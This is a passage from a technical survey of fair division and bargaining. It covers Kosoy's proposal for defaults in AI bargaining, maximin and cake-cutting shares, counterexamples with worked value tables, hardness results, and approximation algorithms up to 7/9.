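A default that works for a large population is hard to find. Using the status quo as the default rules out almost any change, as Cederborg argued. If the default is a world without people, one person who prefers that world can block everything else. A third candidate is the worst that everyone else could do to a person, but then bargaining starts from a situation in which the rest of humanity is trying to harm them.

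Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes calculating each person's default from smaller versions of the same problem. For a group of one, the AI does what that person most wants. For a larger group, the AI calculates, for each member, the best outcome for the others in a world where that member does not exist. A person's default is the lowest utility they get in any of these outcomes. The AI then applies Nash's solution to the full group, measuring gains from those defaults. A person's lowest utility usually comes from the world where they don't exist, but taking the lowest across all the outcomes ensures that the group can always reach an outcome that gives every member at least their default.

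Kosoy illustrates this with n selfish people and one hostile person. Each selfish person gets a utility of 1 for existing and 0 otherwise, while the hostile person loses 1 for every selfish person who exists. With one selfish person, the defaults are 0 for the selfish person and −1 for the hostile person. If the selfish person exists with probability p, the gains are p and 1 − p, and their product is greatest when p is one half. With n selfish people, each exists with probability n/(n + 1), which is 99% when n is 99. The hostile person therefore has little effect on any one person's chances in a large group, although on average almost one of the n selfish people does not exist.

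The proposal works much less well when several people are hostile. With 100 selfish people and 10 hostile ones, the same method gives each selfish person a probability of 100/101 × 100/102 × … × 100/110, or about 59%. The probability falls this far because each additional hostile person bargains from an outcome that the others have already made worse. Kosoy accepts that a better system might give little weight to one person's preferences about another's life.

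Another worry is that the calculation treats a person's non-existence as an acceptable starting point. Kosoy considers a version that keeps everyone in the world but ignores that person's wishes. If others hate the person, however, the person's default could then be worse than death. The calculation is also hard to carry out for large populations. Among n people there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, counting the full group, which is more than a billion for 30 people, so an AI system serving a large population would have to approximate the calculation.

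### One predictor for several groups

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky idea to a single model that makes predictions for several groups, with each group taking the place of a person. A group's default is the error of a baseline that uses no information about individuals, such as predicting the average income for everybody. Its best attainable gain is the reduction in that error from a model of the same type fitted to that group alone. Each group gets some fraction of its best attainable gain, and Han and colleagues choose the model that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible.

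They tested this on workers' incomes in the 2018 American Community Survey. In North Dakota, age is about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. Minimax regret, an existing method that corresponds to the equal-losses rule, gave the non-white group 82% of its best attainable gain and the white group −74%, so the baseline would have served white workers better. Minimax regret treats these losses as equal because a shortfall of 174% of a small gain is about the same size as 18% of a gain ten times larger. The new method gave each group 57% of its best attainable gain.

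Counting the two groups equally, the total reduction in error is about a sixth smaller with equal fractions than under minimax regret. This is because the non-white group gives up 25 percentage points of a large gain, while the white group recovers 131 points of a small one. Someone who thinks a unit of error matters equally in every group has a reason to prefer minimax regret, even though it leaves one group below its default.

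North Dakota is an extreme case, but groups often differ in how much they could gain. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping (by sex or by race) and predictive feature. One group's best attainable gain was more than twice the other's in 26% of them, and the two were within about 25% of each other in only 27%. In Hawaii, with age as the feature, white workers could gain about 3.5 times as much as non-white workers. Minimax regret gave white workers 78% of their best gain and non-white workers 24% of theirs. Using four features together reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

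The new method never leaves a group worse off than the baseline if the baseline is one of the models it can choose. The baseline gives every group a fraction of zero, so the model with the highest minimum gives every group at least zero. This guarantee covers a group's average error, not the outcome for each person in the group. How far the fractions rise above zero depends on how much the groups' needs conflict, and a developer does not know this in advance. A group's fraction is also harder to estimate when the group has very little to gain, because small errors in the data then produce large errors in the fraction.

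With more than two groups, no rule satisfies all four axioms that single out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two. Han and colleagues therefore accept a weaker version of individual monotonicity and use leximin, which makes the lowest fraction as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. They also acknowledge that a different baseline defines a different bargaining problem. Predicting the average is a natural baseline for a model of incomes, but no baseline seems equally natural for a language model that has to answer a contested question.

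### Shares of a set of items

When people are dividing items, the default is that each person receives nothing, and the allocator can define the minimum as a share of what is available. If the items can be split, the allocator can always provide the proportional share by giving everyone an equal part of each item. The maximin share is then the same amount, because a person who divided the items into bundles and received the least valuable one could do no better than an equal part of everything. The two shares differ only when items are indivisible.

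Bai, Munagala and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share*, object that the proportional share can be far too low. Suppose n people each want a different one of n resources. The obvious division gives each person all of the resource they want, but the proportional share guarantees them only 1/n of it. Bai and colleagues propose a share that takes other people's preferences into account. A person's cake-cutting share is the value to them of the best bundle that no one else values at more than their own proportional share. In the example, that is the value of the entire resource they want.

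It would also change the four-goods example if A, B and C could split the goods. A could take good 1 and a third of good 3, worth about 7.7 to A, and B could take good 2 and a third of good 4. C's share would stay at 4, and the remaining two thirds of goods 3 and 4 are worth exactly that to C, so all three can have these amounts at once.

Bai and colleagues prove that it isn't always possible to give everyone their full cake-cutting share. In the worst case, the fraction that everyone can receive shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. A person's share can also fall sharply when someone with the same tastes joins the group. If two people want the same resource and nobody else does, each could have half, but the benchmark entitles each of them to only a proportional share of it. Bai and colleagues define a looser version of the benchmark that avoids this problem.

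The cake-cutting share, like the proportional and maximin shares, still works when a person's utilities are rescaled. But checking whether someone received it requires knowing what everyone else wants, which the other two shares don't require.

### People with unequal entitlements

Some people may have a stronger claim than others, such as senior students choosing courses, or large hospitals that need more medical equipment than small ones. Babaioff and Feige (2024), in *Share-Based Fairness for Arbitrary Entitlements*, give each person an entitlement, a fraction of the whole, with the fractions adding up to 1. A share is a function that takes a person's valuation and entitlement and returns the minimum value they should receive. They call a share feasible if, whatever people's valuations and entitlements, some division gives everyone at least that minimum.

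When people have unequal entitlements, a person's proportional share is their entitlement times the value they place on all the items. This share cannot always be guaranteed when the items are indivisible. The maximin share is harder to adapt, because an entitlement of 0.35 would require dividing the items into 1/0.35 bundles, which is not a whole number. One feasible share promises anyone with an entitlement of at least 0.35 the maximin share for two people, and promises everyone else nothing. It is feasible because entitlements sum to 1, so at most two people can have entitlements that large. This share is unattractive to people below the cutoff, but someone with an entitlement of 0.35 would have good reason to argue for it.

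Suppose two people with entitlements of 0.6 and 0.4 divide two identical goods. The first claims both goods under a rule that gives everything to anyone entitled to more than half. The second claims one good under a rule that guarantees the two-person maximin share to anyone entitled to more than a third. Each rule is feasible by itself, but the allocator cannot satisfy both claims. The best compromise is one good each, which gives the first person half of what they claimed.

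Babaioff and Feige prove that, with additive valuations, some division always gives every person at least half of their minimum under whichever feasible share they choose. The example shows that no higher fraction can be guaranteed in general. An algorithm can find, in a reasonable time, a division that comes as close to half as the allocator likes.

The proof uses an upper limit on the minimum that any feasible share can guarantee. Two people could each have an entitlement of 0.35 and the same valuation. Any share would have to guarantee them the same minimum, so that minimum cannot exceed the value of the worse of two bundles under the best possible division. In general, the limit is the maximin share for the largest number of people who could hold the same entitlement.

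This limit changes in jumps. In the four-goods example, it is 3 for C at an entitlement of one third, but 6 at an entitlement of 0.34, because only two people could each have an entitlement that large. A tiny difference in seniority could therefore double the most C can ask for, which seems hard to justify to people just below the threshold.

Babaioff and Feige had already shown that when people have equal entitlements, an allocator can replace any feasible share with one that is at least as high and that gives people their best guarantee when they report their valuations honestly. They did not find an efficient way to compute the replacement.

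Lotteries do not remove the conflict when entitlements are unequal. Suppose two people, entitled to 0.6 and 0.4, want a single indivisible item. A lottery can give the second person some of their proportional share on average only by sometimes giving them the item. The first person then gets nothing, although a feasible share entitles them to the item. With equal entitlements, a lottery can give everyone their full proportional share on average and at least half of any feasible share in every draw.

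For chores, each person's entitlement becomes a responsibility to do part of the work. Even when these responsibilities differ, an efficient random procedure by Babaioff and Feige guarantees both that nobody's expected burden exceeds their proportional share and that nobody ever bears more than twice the burden that any feasible share would allow.

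## When everyone can receive their maximin share

When two people have equal claims and additive valuations, some division always gives both their maximin share. For three or more people, such a division usually exists, but mathematicians have constructed cases in which every division gives someone less than their share.

### Cases that always work

If everyone has the same valuation, everyone can receive their maximin share. One person divides the goods into n bundles, each worth at least their maximin share. Everyone else values the bundles the same way, so the allocator can hand them out in any order.

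Everyone can still receive their maximin share if all but one person have the same tastes. The items are divided into one bundle per person, so that every bundle is worth at least the maximin share of the people who agree. The person whose tastes differ chooses first. At least one bundle is worth the average or more to them, and the average is their proportional share, which is never below their maximin share. The others accept any of the remaining bundles.

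Two people can both receive their maximin share through divide-and-choose. One person splits the goods into two bundles, making the worse one as good as possible, and so gets at least their maximin share whichever bundle is left. The other person takes the bundle they prefer, which is worth at least half of everything to them, and their maximin share cannot exceed half.

The last step requires additive valuations. *On MMS allocations with few items* (Feige, 2026) describes a non-additive case in which two people share four items arranged in a two-by-two square. One person values any bundle containing a complete row at 2 and any other non-empty bundle at 1. The other person does the same with columns. Each could divide the items into two bundles they value at 2, so both maximin shares are 2. But every row shares an item with every column, so they cannot both receive a bundle they value at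 2.

### Why three people can fail

With three people, one divides and two choose, and the same bundle may be the only one either chooser finds acceptable. The allocator can then try a division made by one of the choosers, but the same problem may arise.

For a while, nobody knew whether every possible division could leave someone below their maximin share. Bouveret and Lemaître, who posed the question, ran extensive simulations and always found a division that gave everyone their maximin share. Procaccia and Wang published the first counterexample in 2014. The version in *Fair Enough* by Kurokawa and colleagues has three people and twelve goods. Each good is worth about a million points, plus some thousands that everyone agrees on, plus or minus a few points that depend on the person. Everyone's maximin share is 4,055,000.

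Because of the millions, the allocator must give each person four goods. The thousands then leave only three possible divisions, one corresponding to each person. In each division, the other two people both want the same bundle, so somebody gets 4,054,999 points or less. This proved that the guarantee can fail, although a loss of one point in four million hardly matters in practice. Kurokawa and colleagues also constructed counterexamples for every larger number of people.

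The early counterexamples needed nⁿ goods for n people, or ten billion goods for ten people. *When Can the Maximin Share Guarantee Be Guaranteed?* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2016) reduced this to at most 3n + 4, or 34 for ten people.

### Nine goods that three people cannot divide

In *A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations*, Feige, Sapir and Tauber (2021) found a much smaller case with a much larger shortfall. Three people, X, Y and Z, share nine goods.

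| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Z | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

Each person's values add up to 120, so nobody's maximin share can exceed 40. Each person can divide the goods into three bundles worth exactly 40 to them, so every maximin share is 40. The next table shows these divisions and what each bundle is worth to the other two people, who agree on every total.

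| Whose division | Bundles | Value of each bundle to each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| X | {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} | 39, 39, 42 |
| Y | {1, 4, 7}, {2, 5, 8}, {3, 6, 9} | 39, 39, 42 |
| Z | {3, 5, 7}, {1, 6, 8, 9}, {2, 4} | 39, 39, 42 |

If the allocator uses X's division, Y and Z both need goods 7, 8 and 9. The other two divisions fail in the same way.

To rule out every other division, Feige and colleagues assign each good the highest value that anyone gives it. These values add up to 122. If a division gave everyone at least 40, each of the three bundles would be worth at least 40 on this scale. Each would also be worth at most 42, because the other two would total at least 80.

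No single good is worth 40, and the only pair worth between 40 and 42 is goods 2 and 4, at 42. If the allocator uses that pair, the other two bundles must be worth exactly 40 each. Good 3 is worth 23, and only goods 5 and 7 together add the missing 17, which produces Z's division.

Otherwise every bundle contains three goods. The bundle with good 9 must be {7, 8, 9} or {3, 6, 9}, since no other three goods including good 9 are worth between 40 and 42. Both are worth 42, so the other two bundles must again be worth exactly 40 each. Good 4 must go with goods 5 and 6 in the first case and with goods 1 and 7 in the second. These are X's and Y's divisions, which have already failed. So somebody gets at most 39, or 39/40 of their maximin share.

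The three people's values for any good differ by at most one point, and all three could rank the goods in the same order, from good 4 down to good 1. Disagreement about which goods are best makes the allocator's task easier. Suppose the allocator has a division that works when everyone ranks the goods identically. The allocator can turn it into a picking order, in which whoever held the r-th best good picks r-th. If people's rankings differ, each person still gets at least their own r-th favourite on that turn, because only r − 1 goods have gone. So the hardest cases, like this one, are those in which people agree on the ranking but not quite on the values.

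Feige and colleagues found the example with an optimisation program, then adjusted the numbers by hand to make the proof easier to check. They also proved that three people dividing eight goods can always receive their full shares, and that with nine goods, no one has to fall short by more than 1/40 of their share. So if people divide at most nine goods and each spreads 100 points over them in whole numbers, some division always gives everyone their full share. With three people, no maximin share can exceed 33 points, so missing it by even one point would be a shortfall of more than 1/40.

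Two people can always both receive their maximin share, but applying the share to each pair in a larger group can still fail. In this pairwise version, each person compares their bundle with what they could guarantee themselves by pooling it with one other person's bundle and dividing the pool in two. *PMMS Allocations Need Not Exist for 3 Agents with Additive Valuations* (Gölz, 2026) shows that with three people and nine goods, sometimes no allocation meets this standard for everyone.

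### Lower ceilings for goods and chores

The nine-good example shows that an allocator cannot always guarantee everyone more than 39/40 of their maximin share. In September 2026, Ezra and Garbuz lowered this limit to 20/21 using an example with four people and eleven goods, where two people have one valuation and the other two have another.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
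| First pair | 1 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 18 |
| Second pair | 1 | 14 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 19 |

Everyone's maximin share is 21. The first pair would divide the goods into {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11}. To the second pair, these bundles are worth 20, 20, 20 and 24, so both of them need goods 10 and 11. The second pair would choose {4, 7, 10}, {1, 5, 11}, {3, 6, 9} and {2, 8}. These are also worth 20, 20, 20 and 24 to the first pair, who both need goods 2 and 8. Ezra and Garbuz used a computer to check all 4,194,304 ways of handing out the goods and found that somebody always gets 20 or less.

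Any example with only two valuations needs at least four people, because a division that gives everyone their maximin share exists whenever all but one person have the same valuation. Adding a person to this example can therefore make such a division possible. Suppose a fifth person joins with the first pair's valuation, along with a twelfth good worth 21 to everyone. The allocator can give the new good to someone in the second pair. Only one person with that valuation then remains, and that person can choose first from a division made by the others. The ceiling of 20/21 therefore applies to a promise for any number of people, but it does not establish how large the shortfall must be in a group of a hundred.

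For chores, a person's maximin share is a limit on their burden. To find it, they divide the chores into n bundles so that the heaviest bundle is as light as possible, and the burden of that bundle is their share. An allocator may have to give someone a heavier burden than their share, and the examples show how much heavier.

| Items | Source | People and items | Maximin share | Best possible result for the person who does worst | Bound |
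|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Feige and colleagues | 3 and 9 | 40 | 39 | 39/40 (97.5%) |
| Goods | Ezra and Garbuz | 4 and 11 | 21 | 20 | 20/21 (95.2%) |
| Chores | Feige and colleagues | 3 and 9 | 43 | 44 | 44/43 (102.3%) |
| Chores | Ezra and Garbuz | 4 and 11 | 90 | 93 | 31/30 (103.3%) |

These bounds may not be final. The fractions that allocators can always achieve are lower than 20/21, so a worse example for goods could still exist.

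### How the shortfall changes with many people

For every n of at least four, Feige and colleagues built a case in which someone loses at least 1/n⁴ of their maximin share. They asked whether the worst possible shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. Ezra and Garbuz do not settle this, but for every sufficiently large n they construct a case with a shortfall of order 1/(log n)², so the worst shortfall cannot shrink to zero quickly.

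The construction uses an error-correcting code, a set of strings of 0s and 1s chosen to be easy to tell apart. Each person gets a different string, or codeword, of length k, and any two codewords differ in at least a quarter of their positions. Codewords of length about 8 log n are enough for n people. There are 2k labels, two for each position, and a person's codeword selects one label from each pair.

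Each good has a value common to everyone, plus a small correction that depends on the person's codeword. The common values are chosen so that everyone can come close to their maximin share only if nearly all the bundles take one of a few simple forms. The conflict is over two special goods, P and Q, and two families of smaller goods, X and Y, each containing one good for every label.

- The person who receives Q needs almost all the Y goods that match their own codeword, to make up for a negative correction on Q.
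- Once those Y goods are with Q, almost all the X goods with the same labels have to go to the person who receives P.
- The person who receives P can accept only a few X goods that do not match their own codeword.

The two codewords must therefore be nearly the same, which the code rules out, so somebody ends up at least k/24 points below a maximin share of 204k³. This shortfall is at least 1/(4,896k²) of the share, and k grows in proportion to log n.

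The constant makes the guaranteed loss tiny: with 65,536 people, k is 128 and the loss is about one part in 80 million. The result matters mathematically because the loss shrinks so slowly. Squaring the population, to about 4.3 billion, only divides the loss by four. So no allocator can promise, for groups of every size n, to give everyone all but 1/√n of their maximin share, for example. Ezra and Garbuz, who used ChatGPT to explore and refine their constructions, obtain a matching result for chores.

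### How many items are safe

An allocator can always give everyone their maximin share if there are few enough goods. With fewer goods than people, every maximin share is zero. With n goods and n people, each person's maximin share is the value of their least-valued good, so giving everyone one good is enough. Feige and colleagues extended this guarantee to n + 5 goods, and Hummel later showed that it holds for any fixed number of extra goods if there are enough people.

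In October 2026, Feige proved that the number of items beyond one per person can grow with the number of people. For some constant c₀ and all sufficiently large n, n people can all receive their maximin shares whenever there are at most n + c₀ log n items. This holds for both goods and chores. Valuations need not be additive, as long as adding a good never makes a bundle worse and adding a chore never makes it better.

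The proof for goods starts by counting the bundles that contain a single good. Suppose there are n people and n + c goods, with c much smaller than n. When a person divides the goods into n non-empty bundles, at least n − c bundles must contain a single good, because only c goods remain after each bundle gets one. Each of those single goods is worth the person's full maximin share, so one good each is enough to satisfy most people.

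The difficulty is confined to at most 5c goods, each of which too few people would accept on its own. A small group has to share these goods, but the allocator can choose who is in it. Feige shows that once the number of people, n, exceeds roughly 2.09ᶜ, there is always a group whose members can all be satisfied, so c can grow in proportion to log n.

A much better guarantee is impossible, because the codeword construction uses about n + 40 log n goods and adding worthless goods to it never removes the conflict. The threshold is therefore n plus some multiple of log n, although the exact multiple is unknown. For additive valuations, Feige's guarantee holds for up to about n + 1.09 log n goods when n is very large.

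This threshold helps little when an allocator has several goods per person, but exceeding it does not make failure likely. In a 2016 paper, Kurokawa and colleagues modeled each person's value for each good as an independent random draw with at least a fixed amount of variation. The probability that a full division exists then approaches 1 as the number of people or goods grows. This agrees with the earlier simulations and suggests that failures are rare. However, the result assumes independence, and real people often agree about which goods are valuable, as X, Y and Z do. Some failures also persist when the values change slightly. In the nine-good example, someone still falls short if every value changes by up to 0.05 points.

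### How hard it is to find out

Before promising everyone their full maximin share, an allocator would want to know whether a division that provides it exists. Gupta and Seetharaman (2026) show in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is Δ_2^P-complete* that no fast method can determine this in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals may be hard, but checking a proposed split is easy. Checking that a division gives everyone at least their maximin share is harder, because it requires knowing those shares, and calculating even one is NP-hard. With two people and additive valuations, calculating a share already involves splitting a list of numbers as evenly as possible.

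Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could instantly get the answer to any question in NP and use each answer to choose the next question. The existence question belongs to this class because one can find each person's maximin share by repeatedly asking whether that person could make every bundle worth at least some amount, and then ask whether any division gives everyone their share. "Complete" means that the problem is also as hard as any other in the class. Gupta and Seetharaman prove this even for five people with additive goods, and extend the result to chores. They mention a draft by Haan that reaches the same conclusion for four people, but Haan has not finished checking it.

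For three people, they prove a weaker form of hardness using the nine goods above. They start with a problem known to be hard: deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into three groups that each add up to T. For each number, they add a good worth 121 times that number to everyone. A difference of one between two groups' sums is then worth 121, which is more than the total value of the nine original goods, 120.

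If an equal split exists, everyone's maximin share is 121T + 40. To meet all three shares, the allocator must split the extra goods equally and then give everyone 40 from the original nine, which is impossible. If no equal split exists, the maximin shares are lower, and Gupta and Seetharaman show that some division meets them all. A fast test for whether some division gives everyone their maximin share would therefore solve the number-splitting problem.

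These results describe the worst cases, and the proofs for three and five people use very large numbers. Small problems are much easier to solve. If three people each spread 100 points over the goods in whole numbers, there are only about a million combinations of their three totals, however many goods there are. A program can go through the goods one at a time, record which combinations are achievable, and check whether any meets all three maximin shares. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of people, so this method soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

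## Algorithms that secure a fixed fraction for everyone

With some collections of goods, no division gives everyone a full maximin share, but an allocator can always give everyone a fixed fraction of it. For additive valuations, the best fraction proved for every number of people is 7/9, or about 78%. Huang and Zhou (2025) proved this in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*, and Lin and colleagues still listed it as the record in November 2026. The proof is long, but it builds on a few simple steps that are enough to guarantee half of each person's maximin share.

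### How to give everyone half

Suppose D, E and F share nine goods.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Each person's values add up to 60, so no maximin share can exceed 20. D can reach 20 with the bundles {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7, 8, 9}, and E and F can reach it with {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. All three shares are therefore 20.

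The allocator scales each person's values by dividing them by that person's maximin share, so that every share becomes 1. *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares* (Garg and Taki, 2019) explains that this does not change what fraction of their share a bundle gives anyone. After scaling, each of the n people values the full set of goods at n or more, because that person can split the goods into n bundles worth at least 1 each. The target of one half corresponds to 10 points in the table.

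**Single valuable goods.** If someone values one good at 1/2 or more, they take it and leave. Each person who stays could originally divide the goods into n bundles, each worth at least 1 to them. Removing one good leaves at least n − 1 of those bundles intact for the n − 1 people who remain, so each person's maximin share is still at least 1. Researchers call this step a valid reduction because one person leaves satisfied and nobody else's maximin share falls. The allocator repeats it until nobody left values any remaining good at 1/2 or more.

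**Bag filling.** The allocator now puts the remaining goods into a bag, one at a time and in any order, until someone values the bag at 1/2 or more. That person takes the bag and leaves, and the allocator starts another. If several people value the bag at 1/2 or more, any of them can have it. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*, compare this to an old cake-cutting method in which a knife moves slowly across the cake until someone calls "stop".

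The goods cannot run out before everyone has a bag. Suppose k people are left when bag filling starts, so each of them values the remaining goods at k or more. After j bags have been taken, anyone still waiting valued each of those bags at less than 1/2 before its last good went in, because otherwise the filling would have stopped. The last good added less than 1/2, so each bag took away less than 1, and the goods that remain are worth at least k − j to this person. Since they are still waiting, j is at most k − 1, so the remaining goods are worth at least 1 to them, and they need only 1/2. Everyone therefore gets a bag worth at least half their maximin share, and the allocator can give any leftover goods to anybody.

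In the example, D takes good 1, worth 12 to them. Neither E nor F values any other good at 10 or more, so good 2 goes into the bag, where it is worth 7 to E and 9 to F. Adding good 3 raises the bag's value to 13 for E and 17 for F, so either could take the bag. If E takes it, the remaining goods are still worth 40 to F, who takes goods 4 and 5, worth 14 to them. D, E and F now have 60%, 65% and 70% of their shares, respectively, and four goods are left over.

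A better division gives goods 1 and 2 to D, goods 4, 7 and 9 to E, and the rest to F. These are worth 20, 22 and 30 to them respectively, so everyone gets a full share. Bag filling can easily miss such a division because each person leaves as soon as they have enough, but it always secures the fixed fraction for everyone.

The allocator doesn't need to know the maximin shares, which are hard to calculate. They can instead scale each person's values so that the remaining goods are worth an average of 1 per remaining person, and rescale whenever someone leaves with a single good. The same proof then shows that everyone gets at least half their average, and therefore at least half their maximin share, because the average is never below that share.

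### From a half to three quarters

Bag filling is wasteful because the last good added to a bag can be worth almost as much as the target. If no good is worth more than a quarter of a share to anyone, the same argument guarantees everyone three quarters of a share, so better algorithms concentrate on the large goods.

People may disagree about which goods are most valuable, but the allocator can start with imaginary goods that everyone ranks in the same order. *Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types* (Garg and Shahkar, 2025) describes the standard construction. The allocator sorts each person's values from largest to smallest and treats the j-th value as that person's value for imaginary good j. Sorting doesn't change anyone's maximin share, which depends only on the values themselves.

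| Imaginary good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

With a common ordering, the allocator can safely give certain pairs of goods to one person and remove both the person and the pair. Suppose someone accepts goods n and n + 1. Each remaining person had a division into n bundles worth at least 1 each to them, and at least one of those bundles contains two of the top n + 1 goods. Swapping those two for goods n and n + 1, the least valuable of the top n + 1, doesn't reduce the value of any other bundle. Removing the pair then leaves n − 1 bundles that are all still worth at least 1. A similar argument works for giving away goods 2n − 1, 2n and 2n + 1 together.

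In the example, three quarters of a share is 15. No single good is worth that much, but imaginary goods 3 and 4 are together worth 15 to D, who takes them. Two people are left, so the algorithm next tries the second and third remaining goods, imaginary goods 2 and 5. They are worth 14 to E and 16 to F, so F takes them and E gets everything else.

The allocator then assigns the real goods using a picking order based on who holds each imaginary good: E, F, D, D, F and then E four times. E picks good 7, F picks good 2, D picks goods 1 and 4, F picks good 5, and E gets the rest. D ends up with goods worth 21, E with 32 and F with 18. F has 90% of a share, and D and E each have more than a full share. D and F do better than they did with the imaginary goods because their favourites differ from other people's.

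If these steps do not satisfy everyone, Garg and Taki start a bag for each remaining person. Each bag begins with two of the top 2n goods, pairing the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. The earlier steps ensure that every other good is worth less than 1/4 to everyone, so adding these goods one at a time never takes a bag far above the target value. The difficult part of the proof is showing that enough small goods remain even though some of the starting pairs may already be worth more than a full share to people who do not receive them.

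### The sequence of improvements

Procaccia and Wang proved in 2014 that everyone can be guaranteed 2/3 of their maximin share, in the same paper that gave the first example where not everyone can get a full share. Their algorithm is fast only when the number of people is fixed. *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations* (Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues, 2015) gave an algorithm that is fast for any number of people, but its guarantee falls short of 2/3 by an arbitrarily small amount. Ghodsi and colleagues raised the fraction to 3/4 in 2018 with a long proof, which Garg and Taki then simplified. *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gave an even simpler proof and a better fraction for small groups. A few months later, *Breaking the 3/4 Barrier for Approximate Maximin Share* (Akrami and Garg, 2023) gave a guarantee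 slightly above 3/4 for groups of every size.

| Date | Fraction | Percentage | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2/3 | 66.7% | Procaccia and Wang | The first substantial improvement on a half |
| 2018 | 3/4 | 75% | Ghodsi and colleagues | Better treatment of large goods |
| 2019 | 3/4 + 1/(12n) | Just over 75% for large n | Garg and Taki | A much simpler proof, and a fast algorithm for 3/4 |
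| March 2023 | 3/4 + the smaller of 1/36 and 3/(16n − 4) | 77.8% for up to seven people | Akrami and colleagues | A tighter analysis of the same method |
| July 2023 | 3/4 + 3/3836 | 75.1% | Akrami and Garg | A fixed gain over 3/4 for every n |
| October 2025 | 10/13 | 76.9% | Heidari and colleagues | Flexible choice of which goods to give away |
| November 2025 | 7/9 | 77.8% | Huang and Zhou | A separate imaginary division for each person |

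The later records improve on the March 2023 formula only for larger groups. That formula already gives 7/9 for up to seven people and at least 10/13 for up to ten. At 240 people it gives exactly 3/4 + 3/3836, so Akrami and Garg's result is better only for groups of more than 240.

Progress slowed at 3/4 because, above that fraction, one of Garg and Taki's steps may lower the maximin share of the people who remain. In this step, one person takes goods 1 and 2n + 1 and leaves. If a remaining person values the pair at no more than 1, that person's maximin share does not fall. Even if the two goods came from different bundles, those bundles were worth at least 2 together, so their remaining goods form one bundle worth at least 1. When the target is α, earlier steps ensure that good 1 is worth less than α and good 2n + 1 less than α/3. The pair is therefore worth less than 4α/3, which guarantees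 a value of at most 1 only if α is at most 3/4.

### How the proofs of 10/13 and 7/9 work

Heidari and colleagues accept that this step may lower someone's maximin share, but choose the second good to limit the damage. The allocator pairs good 1 with good x, the least valuable good that still brings someone up to 10/13. Suppose the pair is worth more than 1 to a person who stays. Good 1 and good x + 1 must together be worth less than 10/13 to that person, because otherwise the allocator would have used good x + 1. The drop in value from good x to good x + 1 is therefore more than 3/13. An earlier step ensures that good x is worth less than 10/39, so good x + 1 and all later goods are each worth less than 1/39 to this person. Goods this small overfill a bag only slightly, which helps make up for the lower share.

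Heidari and colleagues measure this trade-off using calibration functions, which are adjusted versions of people's values. The functions appear only in the proof and do not affect who gets what.

The allocator also delays some decisions. Several people may be willing to accept the same early bundle before it is clear which of them will be hardest to satisfy, so the allocator treats early assignments as provisional. Once it can give out no more bundles this way, it divides people by whether a particular medium-sized good is worth at least 3/13 to them. It then reassigns the early bundles to as many people as possible from the group that has priority. Members of that group also go first if several people want the same bag later.

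Huang and Zhou's allocator follows a simpler routine. With k people left, it checks whether anyone would accept goods 1 and k + 1, and then goods 1, k + 1 and 2k + 1. If someone would, it replaces the extra goods with less valuable ones where possible, saving the better goods for later. If nobody accepts the three goods, it starts a bag with them.

The new idea in Huang and Zhou's proof is to give each waiting person an imaginary division of the goods, which they call a private witness allocation. Some of its bundles can be worth less than a full share, whereas many earlier proofs required every waiting person to be able to divide the remaining goods into enough bundles worth a full share each. The imaginary division starts as the person's own best division. When somebody else leaves with real goods, Huang and Zhou remove imaginary items that rank at least as high and rearrange the rest into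 one fewer bundle. The best imaginary item is never worth more than the best remaining real good, and the same holds for the second best and so on. So if the imaginary division has enough value, the real goods do too.

Huang and Zhou illustrate this with three people and 17 goods. Everyone's maximin share is 54 and the target is 42. One person leaves with two goods that are worth 55 to someone who is still waiting. The waiting person valued all the goods at 162, so 107 remains, which is 1 short of two bundles worth 54 each. A proof that required two full bundles would fail here, but Huang and Zhou continue with imaginary bundles worth 54 and 53. Another person then takes four goods that the waiting person values at 39, leaving a single imaginary bundle worth 68. The waiting person receives five real goods worth 44. Most of the proof shows that the shortfalls never build up too far. To do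 this, they track the large goods individually and use smaller goods to replace the value that bundles lose.

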